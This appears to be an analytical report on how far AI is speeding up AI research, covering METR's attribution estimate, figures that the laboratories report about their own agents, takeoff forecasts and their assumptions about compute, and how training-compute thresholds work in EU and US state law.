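If AI makes researchers $K$ times as productive, they have $K$ times as many ideas to test, and it becomes worthwhile for the company to increase its research compute $K$-fold too. Progress then rises $K$-fold, with 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) coming from labour and 45% from compute. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute.

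Tadepalli inferred the amount of extra compute from what a sensible company would do. He concedes that AI would deserve more of the credit if extra compute became steeply more expensive, but the cost per unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute to restore the full 80%. He quotes a researcher METR interviewed who described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". The split does not show what AI or compute would have achieved alone, because in his model AI gives Anthropic more to test, which leads it to buy the extra compute.

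### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Claude models, and people supervised the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the figure as a way for the public to follow how much AI development is done by AI.

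The share of work that agents do is hard to convert into a speed-up. If agents did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, the staff would get through only 1.35 times as much ($1/0.74$). The tenfold speed-up that Cotra infers would therefore have to come mostly from agents helping with work that people still lead. METR found that such help accounted for most of the gain, but for a tenfold speed-up agents would have to help with nearly every step.

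OpenAI has published measures of what its agents do and how often they succeed. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Jungco's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). Agents often fail, so this does not amount to three extra colleagues per researcher.

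OpenAI published success rates on 18 November in a second report with the same main title. Of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to give agents, and they may now choose harder ones, so the rise from 23% could understate or overstate the improvement.

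OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to lag behind such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks, and it said that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. There is some evidence that models are getting better at judgement too. Cunningham's team cites a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* between the decisions of its models and its researchers at points in AI research projects. Mythos Preview's choices were better than the researchers' 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, choosing well at one step of an existing project is easier than choosing the project, and Anthropic was judging its own models.

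### Whether AI research can work like checkable search

Patel, who had pressed Sutskever on how a small laboratory would test its ideas, has since become much more optimistic about AI doing the research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) compares AI research with mathematics, where AI recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI excels at problems with checkable answers because it is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many fields. In his view, this kind of search would be worth even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want understanding, so they value a new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures, whereas AI developers mainly want a recipe that trains better models, whether or not anyone understands why it works.

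His historical example is the Transformer. Before 2017, many researchers already saw attention, its central component, as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long passages. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told Patel that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. If so, the remaining step was to combine known parts. But the right combination is much easier to pick out in hindsight. A fairer test would give an AI system only the literature available in 2015 and count how many plausible designs it tried before it reached the Transformer.

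The count matters because checking an idea in AI research takes far more compute than checking a proof. A computer can check most proofs quickly, but checking a training method requires training models. The published experiments in the Transformer paper took about $10^{20}$ FLOP. Testing a thousand ideas at that scale would take $10^{23}$ FLOP, or about a day on 1,200 H100s at their rated speed. Barnett projected that the typical successful innovation of 2028 would need $10^{24}$ FLOP, and testing a thousand ideas at that scale would keep 100,000 H100s busy for nearly four months. Patel's comparison therefore holds for ideas that show their value in small runs. For other ideas, the supply of chips limits progress however many ideas an AI can propose. Cunningham's team listed such compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against an acceleration.

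Tadepalli takes METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck lies ahead to mean that Anthropic can keep increasing its compute for experiments. If so, experimental compute would still be a limit, but one that Anthropic can afford to raise. Companies with less money could not.

The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already improving AI, but doubts that the process will run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses Cunningham's model to estimate that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The low end of that range matches the fivefold gap between 3% and 15% a point. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that heavy AI use brings sharply diminishing returns, and that just keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources.

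Naam also wrote in September that he saw no sign of a runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, weakens that point, at least for Anthropic. It weakens his main argument less, because the pace of progress can double even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. For example, OpenAI's 100-fold increase in compute for agents would raise research effort for a while even if the agents never improved. Laboratories cannot repeat such an increase many times, since an input that starts at 1% of research compute can grow at most 100-fold before it uses all of it.

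### Optimising the present method or finding another

Lambert questions the kind of progress AI will bring rather than its speed. He expects AI to automate much of pre-training research in two to three years, at least the design and data selection for today's class of models. He also expects agents to be superhuman at optimizing GPU performance, because measures such as tokens per second and FLOP per token are easy to check. But he thinks they will make most of these easy gains within a few years. Larger savings would then depend on designing chips and models together, which takes longer.

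Inference code is the weak point in Lambert's forecast, because it was one of the areas where OpenAI's agents did worst, succeeding a quarter of the time. That rate may only reflect how hard the remaining problems are. Cunningham's team argues that an acceleration built on efficiency gains would be temporary. If software already achieves 50% of a chip's rated speed, perfect software can only double that speed. And if training needs two processes that use equal compute, and AI improves only one of them, total compute can fall by at most half.

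The same paper distinguishes between narrow capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, and broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI could speed up its own development on narrow measures while its broad abilities improve at the old rate. The team thinks that agents may be good at raising benchmark scores but worse at making the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments, which is close to what Sutskever means by generalisation. Toby Ord makes a similar objection about mathematics, where he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

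The evidence on methods that AI has discovered gives some support to both sides. Google researchers found the basic design of EfficientNet, the 2019 image-recognition network, partly by automated search, but people chose what the search could vary and how to score the results. METR concluded that Anthropic's language models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

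Cunningham's team also describes how narrow progress could become broad. A system used only to raise a benchmark score might come across a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use them. The laboratories' figures cannot show how likely this is, because they mostly cover tasks for which researchers can already define success.

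## What forecasts of AI progress assume

Forecasters who predict when AI will reach a given level of capability have to assume how fast compute will grow, how fast methods will improve, and how much the improvement in methods depends on the growth in compute. Some forecasters write these assumptions down as formulas. Others extend a trend in what AI can do and leave the assumptions unstated.

### Extending a trend

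METR's time horizon is a popular trend to extend. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, includes a worked forecast that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes. Eight doublings make that 166 hours, or about one working month, and at the past rate of 218 days each they take

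$$8 \times 218 \text{ days} \approx 4.8 \text{ years}$$

which puts month-long tasks in the second half of 2029.

The calculation has no term for compute, staff or ideas. It works as long as whatever produced the doublings continues. Kwa and colleagues instead expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss, and AI to speed up its own development once horizons reached tens of hours.

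The forecast date also depends on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes six months. If every later doubling takes just as long, horizons grow exponentially but stay finite. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into $6/(1-0.9) = 60$ months. Seven years of data can barely distinguish the two cases. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing a parameter of this kind could move another group's forecast of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

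### Davidson's compute-centric model

Compute-centric forecasts do name a cause. Cotra wrote the best-known early one, Biological Anchors, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take to train human-level AI and how fast developers' effective compute was growing, so the date followed by division:

$$\text{years left} = \frac{\ln(E_{\text{needed}}/E_{\text{now}})}{\ln g_C + \ln g_A}$$

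$E$ is effective compute, and $g_C$ and $g_A$ are the yearly growth factors of compute and of algorithmic efficiency.

Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, assumes that capabilities rise continuously with training compute and with work on better algorithms. It also assumes that AI systems that can do part of that work speed up the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

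These models forecast compute well but underestimated algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judged Cotra's premises impressively correct but her date for human-level AI about twenty years too late compared with what forecasters now expect. According to the post, as quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy, but they assumed algorithms would improve 30% a year when the real figure was 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet.

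Over ten years, 30% a year compounds to a 14-fold gain and 200% a year to a 59,000-fold gain. At the recent growth rate of training compute, making up the difference would take five and a half years of scaling. The 200% figure is one disputed estimate, the threefold yearly rate from language models, so a forecaster who uses it today could also overestimate or underestimate progress.

### The AI Futures Project's model

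The model that METR found so sensitive comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research within a few years. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, a system so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

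In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, replaced the time horizon as their preferred guide. They now gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a twofold uplift at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a 20-fold uplift at the milestone, so

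$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04-fold would put it in spring 2030.

This simple version has no term for compute, but the full model forecasts effective compute and adjusts its growth for trends in compute, staff and automation. It treats the Epoch Capabilities Index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, with the index at 161 in August and rising 15 points a year. It also assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland's own forecast is later than the model's, partly because he thinks data may be a tighter limit than this assumption implies.

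The August version also simulates the leading company's training runs for the first time. A better method helps only once the company has trained a model with it, which takes chips and time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says this makes very fast acceleration less likely. Simulating the runs also lets the forecasters estimate the effect of a cut in compute.

Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, it sped progress up by about $2^{0.8}$, or 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their forecasts much earlier. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the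 best human team without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put even odds on it arriving before 2029.

They reached the new date in several ways:

| Method | What it extends | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent gains in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
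| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's record of how much R&D work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing value of each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The first four methods extrapolate recent rates of progress, so they assume that whatever growth in compute contributed to those rates will continue. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from the same company over the same months.

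The filtered model is the only one here that simulates how compute, staff and automation interact. To filter it, the forecasters discarded every simulated future in which AI was not speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Most of the remaining futures had parameters that implied very fast progress all along, so the median date is only three months away. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median date moved later.

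All of this depends on METR's guess. At the low end of its range, with the same 80% attribution, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. The model assigned the new evidence a probability of less than 4%, so it may need revision, as its authors accept, but some of the surprise may also come from an estimate that is too high.

### Tying algorithms to compute

Lifland and colleagues let AI research labour push algorithms forward. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments is the only input that matters. They use two equations. The time horizon $Y$ depends on effective compute, $AC$:

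$$Y = F(AC)$$

and $A$ follows the Jones model, with experimental compute $E$ as the whole of research effort:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

If training and experimental compute rise together at a steady rate, and returns to research are $\lambda/\beta$ as before, then

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

Here $g$ is a logarithmic growth rate, and $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute increases by 1% and methods stay the same. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

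To check whether $\gamma$ is roughly constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope fitted 30 data points well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It gave $\gamma \approx 0.454$, so a tenfold increase in training compute raises the horizon about 2.8-fold. If returns to research ($\lambda/\beta$) are about 0.95, the horizon would double about every six months when compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and nearly every 14 months when compute grows twofold a year.

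The comparison supports the first equation but doesn't test the second, because comparing two families of finished models with the methods fixed can't show that better methods come only from compute. The history since 2018 can't show this either. OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons both grew roughly exponentially, which would also have happened if algorithms had improved at a steady rate independently of compute.

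Whitfill's team took OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that growth continues at the 2029 to 2030 rate afterwards. On that path, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the period of slower growth.

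The delay could be longer still, because the largest models gained a little less from extra compute than the straight line predicts. With a fitted curve that allows for this, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years rather than two.

Adding human researchers as a second input changes little. Whitfill's team found that halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Their calculation gives labour a weight of 0.67, but Ho and Whitfill had estimated that weight for compute. Swapping the two weights to correct this raises the figure to about 47%, which slightly strengthens the result. However, staff numbers in this version grow 1.6-fold a year, and the model excludes by design the possibility that AI researchers could multiply far faster.

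### How fast compute can keep growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in the company's sales by July.

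Developers can outgrow chip output for a while by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Suppose their compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold. Their share then rises 1.8-fold a year, and from 25% it would reach 100% in

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 1.8} \approx 2.4 \text{ years}$$

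The real limit would come sooner, because Google, Meta and many others want chips too. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* depends on the same kind of shift. It projects that the leading company's compute will grow 40-fold by December 2027, while the world's stock will grow only about tenfold.

Company spending has kept up so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. But customers compete with research for those chips. In May, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the world's capacity to serve AI output was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing roughly tenfold.

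A developer can also protect its largest training runs by taking chips from experiments, since final runs use a minority of its research compute. Training compute would then keep rising after growth in total compute slowed. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, the developer's methods would improve more slowly as a result.

Electricity supply has not visibly slowed the construction of AI data centres yet. In January 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, and they needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's consumption (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. One site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and has a capital cost of $35 billion.

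Money looks like the nearer limit. The largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. By June, their capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that, they would have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same pace.

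The autumn fall in AI shares is therefore relevant to forecasts. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. The fall does not affect chips already in data centres, and orders already placed will probably sustain growth through 2027. More expensive capital would affect growth later, around the time OpenAI's own projection already shows it slowing.

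If spending stopped growing, cheaper hardware would still raise compute roughly 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year. For compute to double every year, spending would therefore still have to rise by a third to a half annually. That would be a marked slowdown from the present pace.

### A slowdown worked through

Suppose that compute growth falls from 4.5-fold to twofold a year. Before the slowdown, with algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute grows $4.5 \times 3 = 13.5$-fold a year. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year despite the slowdown, effective compute then grows sixfold a year.

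If their progress depends on compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, it slows in the same proportion. Threefold progress alongside 4.5-fold compute growth implies a ratio of $\ln 3/\ln 4.5 \approx 0.73$, so algorithms now improve $2^{0.73} \approx 1.66$-fold a year and effective compute grows only about 3.3-fold. The time needed for a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute is $\ln 1000$ divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

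| Case | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates continue | 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Compute slows, algorithms do not | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Compute slows and algorithms with it | 2 | 1.66 | 3.3 | 5.8 |

Under Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of $\gamma$, a 1,000-fold gain lengthens the time horizon about 23-fold, roughly from a day's work to a month's. The slowdown delays that by a little over a year if ideas are independent of compute, and by three years if they depend on it. Even with the same outlook for chips, a forecast can therefore be off by two years if it gets the link between chips and ideas wrong.

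The truth probably lies between the last two rows. Improvements that help larger runs more make the slowest case more likely, because they lose part of their value once runs stop growing. Help from AI makes faster progress more likely. If AI made algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, they would improve $3^{1.7} \approx 6.5$-fold a year, and the 1,000-fold gain would again take 2.7 years even with compute growing only twofold a year.

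### Waiting for a breakthrough

These sums treat algorithmic progress as smooth. Sutskever's four examples of landmark discoveries fall within the fourteen years from 2012 to 2026, which is one every 3.5 years. He did not offer them as a complete list, so the rate is only a rough guide. If breakthroughs arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of none in the next three years is

$$e^{-3/3.5} \approx 0.42$$

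The chance of exactly one is 36%, and of two or more 21%.

To see what this does to a forecast, take the sixfold case and split its progress into a smooth part and a lumpy part. Suppose each breakthrough is worth a tenfold gain in effective compute. One every 3.5 years contributes 1.9-fold a year on average, which leaves 3.1-fold from compute and ordinary improvements. The average growth is still sixfold, but the time to a 1,000-fold gain now depends on luck:

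- With no breakthrough, it takes 6.1 years. The chance of that is about 18%.
- One breakthrough within about four years shortens the wait to 4.1 years.
- Two within the first two years cut it to 2.0 years or less, with a chance of about 12%.

The median is 4.1 years, close to the smooth calculation's 3.9, but an 80% interval runs from 2.0 to 6.1 years, so a forecast that gives only the median leaves out most of the effect of lumpy progress. The median hardly moves because the lumpy forecast has the same average growth as the smooth one, so lucky and unlucky runs roughly balance. The range widens in both directions because a tenfold jump equals two years of ordinary progress, and nobody knows whether the next few years will bring none, one or two such jumps.

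This limit on the long end of the range applies only if ordinary progress can reach the goal without a breakthrough. If breakthroughs arrive every 3.5 years on average, the median wait for one is 2.4 years, but there is a 10% chance that it takes more than eight. If the goal needs three in succession, the median is about nine years and the 80% interval runs from four to 19 years.

### Where the forecasters part ways

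That last range is close to the 5 to 20 years that Sutskever gave Patel for a system that learns like a person, which would mean 2030 to 2045. He didn't derive his range this way, and the match may be a coincidence. But it is the kind of range to expect from someone who thinks the decisive input is an idea nobody has had yet.

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about a different input. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026), Erdil traced their disagreement to the likelihood of a software-only singularity, a self-sustaining acceleration that continues over many orders of magnitude with fixed compute and roughly fixed data from outside the models. Erdil gives it a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence in that time is more likely than not. Erdil's median date for full automation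 is 2040.

Erdil expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and to control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed, but he doubts that the loop can run without growing inputs. He thinks the second equation in Whitfill and colleagues' model is roughly right for now, while Kokotajlo thinks AI labour will soon make it wrong. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

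Kokotajlo and Sutskever have more similar views of the problem than their forecast dates suggest. Kokotajlo accepts that current systems need far too much data to learn things, but he expects AI to find the missing idea and fix this weakness fairly quickly once it does the research. Sutskever's range allows much more time to find that idea.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes an intermediate position, putting the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also criticised forecasters for changing their minds so much over one report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving.

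Waiting will only slowly show whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right. Suppose the chance of a software-only singularity by the end of 2029 is 50% on Kokotajlo's view and 15% on Erdil's. If it happens, the odds between the two views shift 3.3-fold towards Kokotajlo's, but if it doesn't, they shift only 1.7-fold towards Erdil's, because Kokotajlo's view also gave that outcome a 50% chance.

Observing a developer's progress while its experimental compute stayed flat would be much more informative. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving at the old rate or faster, Whitfill and colleagues' model would be wrong and Erdil's doubts would look much weaker. If progress slowed in proportion, Kokotajlo's forecast would lose its main support. No leading laboratory has reason to run that test deliberately, but tighter financing might force one into something similar.

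Even then, it would take time to tell which slowdown case is correct. One year after compute growth drops to twofold, the two cases differ by a factor of 1.8 in effective compute but only 1.3 in time horizon, which is well within the ordinary scatter between models. After three years, the gap in time horizon is about 2.2-fold. Laboratories could see the difference much sooner in their own records of how much compute each improvement saves.

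A test of Sutskever's view would look at whether models start to learn unfamiliar skills from far fewer examples, and whether that comes from training larger versions of present systems or from a method that a person or an automated researcher had to discover. Faster progress on coding and mathematics would not refute his view.

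## Training-compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. Developers who train models above a threshold must give the authorities information, take precautions, or both. The threshold is $10^{25}$ FLOP in the European Union and $10^{26}$ in California and New York. These thresholds stay fixed while training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

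### The rules as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The European Commission can also add a model below this threshold because of its capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

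The European Commission's *Recital 111* counts all the compute meant to improve a model before release, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to Recital 112, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of these models must then address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

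The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model must publish a short report when it releases one and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only these larger companies face the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation.

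New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same $10^{26}$ threshold and revenue test, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law of very similar scope that also requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The audits start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

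No U.S. federal law sets a training-compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would restore that threshold. According to BillTrack50, it would also override state laws that impose their own risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on AI developers. The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). After the midterm elections, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) still described a federal standard as only a possibility.

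| Law | Line (FLOP) | Status | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | In force since January 2026 | The Legislature, with yearly official advice |
| New York RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | In force from January 2027 | The Legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $10^{26}$ | In committee | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards |

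How each threshold can be changed, shown in the last column, may matter more than its current value. The Commission has to amend the EU threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. In California, the Department of Technology will only make recommendations, starting by 1 January 2027. An earlier draft let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. The federal bill would let the Under Secretary increase the thresholds by rule, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) mentions no power to lower them.

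A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover a particular dangerous capability has to fall as methods improve. California told its Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on models at the frontier, which suggests raising the threshold over time. But the Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

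### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for governing AI through compute. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and thousands of them in one place use a lot of electricity. Compute is also easy to count, and thresholds mostly rely on this advantage. A developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned training run from the size of the model and the amount of text, but it cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Scaling laws link the FLOP count to capability.

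In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more limited use. They would use the threshold as a first filter to pick out a small number of models for closer examination, with evaluations of those models then determining what precautions the developer must take. Some mistakes are acceptable in a filter, because the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to do some testing and paperwork. The EU's rule comes fairly close to this design, but California's does not, because its threshold defines which models are covered and no official can add one that falls below it.

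The current thresholds exclude most developers. At a third of an H100's rated speed, $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 83 million GPU-hours, or roughly $170 million at $2 an hour. An earlier version of the New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, also required a compute cost above $100 million, so lawmakers had such costs in mind.

California's law tells officials to look for a definition that lets developers determine before training whether the law will cover them, is simple to apply, and can be verified by outsiders. Compute does well on the first two criteria but worse on the third, because developers seldom publish their totals and two published figures for the Transformer differ threefold. If methods improve threefold a year, an error of that size equals a year of progress in methods.

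### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models had repeatedly outperformed much larger, older ones, and developers could add a lot of capability after pre-training with little extra compute. If governments used thresholds anyway, she wanted them adjusted as the field changed and combined with other measures of risk.

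Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, but argue that no other measure is available as early and as cheaply, and that a filter does not have to measure risk precisely. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much harm a poor filter does, which depends on whether regulators treat a model below the threshold as safe.

Events since 2024 have favoured Hooker's criticism of the specific threshold. GPT-5 took less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5, and by Anthropic's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. If Anthropic's figure includes all the compute that California's law counts, those models are not frontier models under that law, although they were among the best in the world. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but the law would not require a less forthcoming company to report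 on a model trained with that amount of compute.

### How fast the line wears away

Suppose a dangerous capability needs a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP today, and better methods cut the requirement by a factor $g$ each year. The time until $10^{25}$ is enough is

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

The main estimates of the yearly rate, which researchers dispute, give very different answers:

| Yearly factor | Where the estimate comes from | Time from $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ |
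|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Small models trained on the same text | 4.9 years |
| 3 | Language models up to 2023 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | Ho's best guess in February 2026 | 1 year |
| 16 | Least compute used at each capability level, median | 10 months |
| 60 | The same, weighted average | 7 months |

The last two rows are closest to what a regulator needs to know, because a threshold fails when anyone reaches the capability with less compute than the threshold, but they are also the least reliable.

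California's definition stops covering the capability once the compute needed to reach it drops below $10^{26}$ operations, while the EU's presumption covers it until the requirement drops below $10^{25}$. The last column shows how much longer the EU's lower threshold covers the capability. California's yearly review may be too slow at the faster rates. If the Legislature takes a year to act on the advice and efficiency improves tenfold annually, the compute requirement falls tenfold in that time.

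A threshold lowered to $10^{24}$ FLOP to keep up would cover a large number of harmless models. At the same prices as before, a run of that size costs about $1.7 million, which many startups and some universities can afford.

### What slows the erosion and what speeds it up

The table assumes that each improvement helps equally at every scale, but the most important ones may not. The slopes Gundlach and colleagues fitted for LSTMs and Transformers imply that the factor by which such an improvement cuts compute nearly halves with each tenfold drop in the compute the old method needed. Suppose a new method with the same difference in slope cuts a requirement of $10^{26}$ FLOP tenfold. It would cut a requirement of $10^{25}$ about fivefold and one of $10^{24}$ less than threefold. The compute needed for a capability could then fall below the American threshold quickly but take much longer to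 fall to what a small group can afford.

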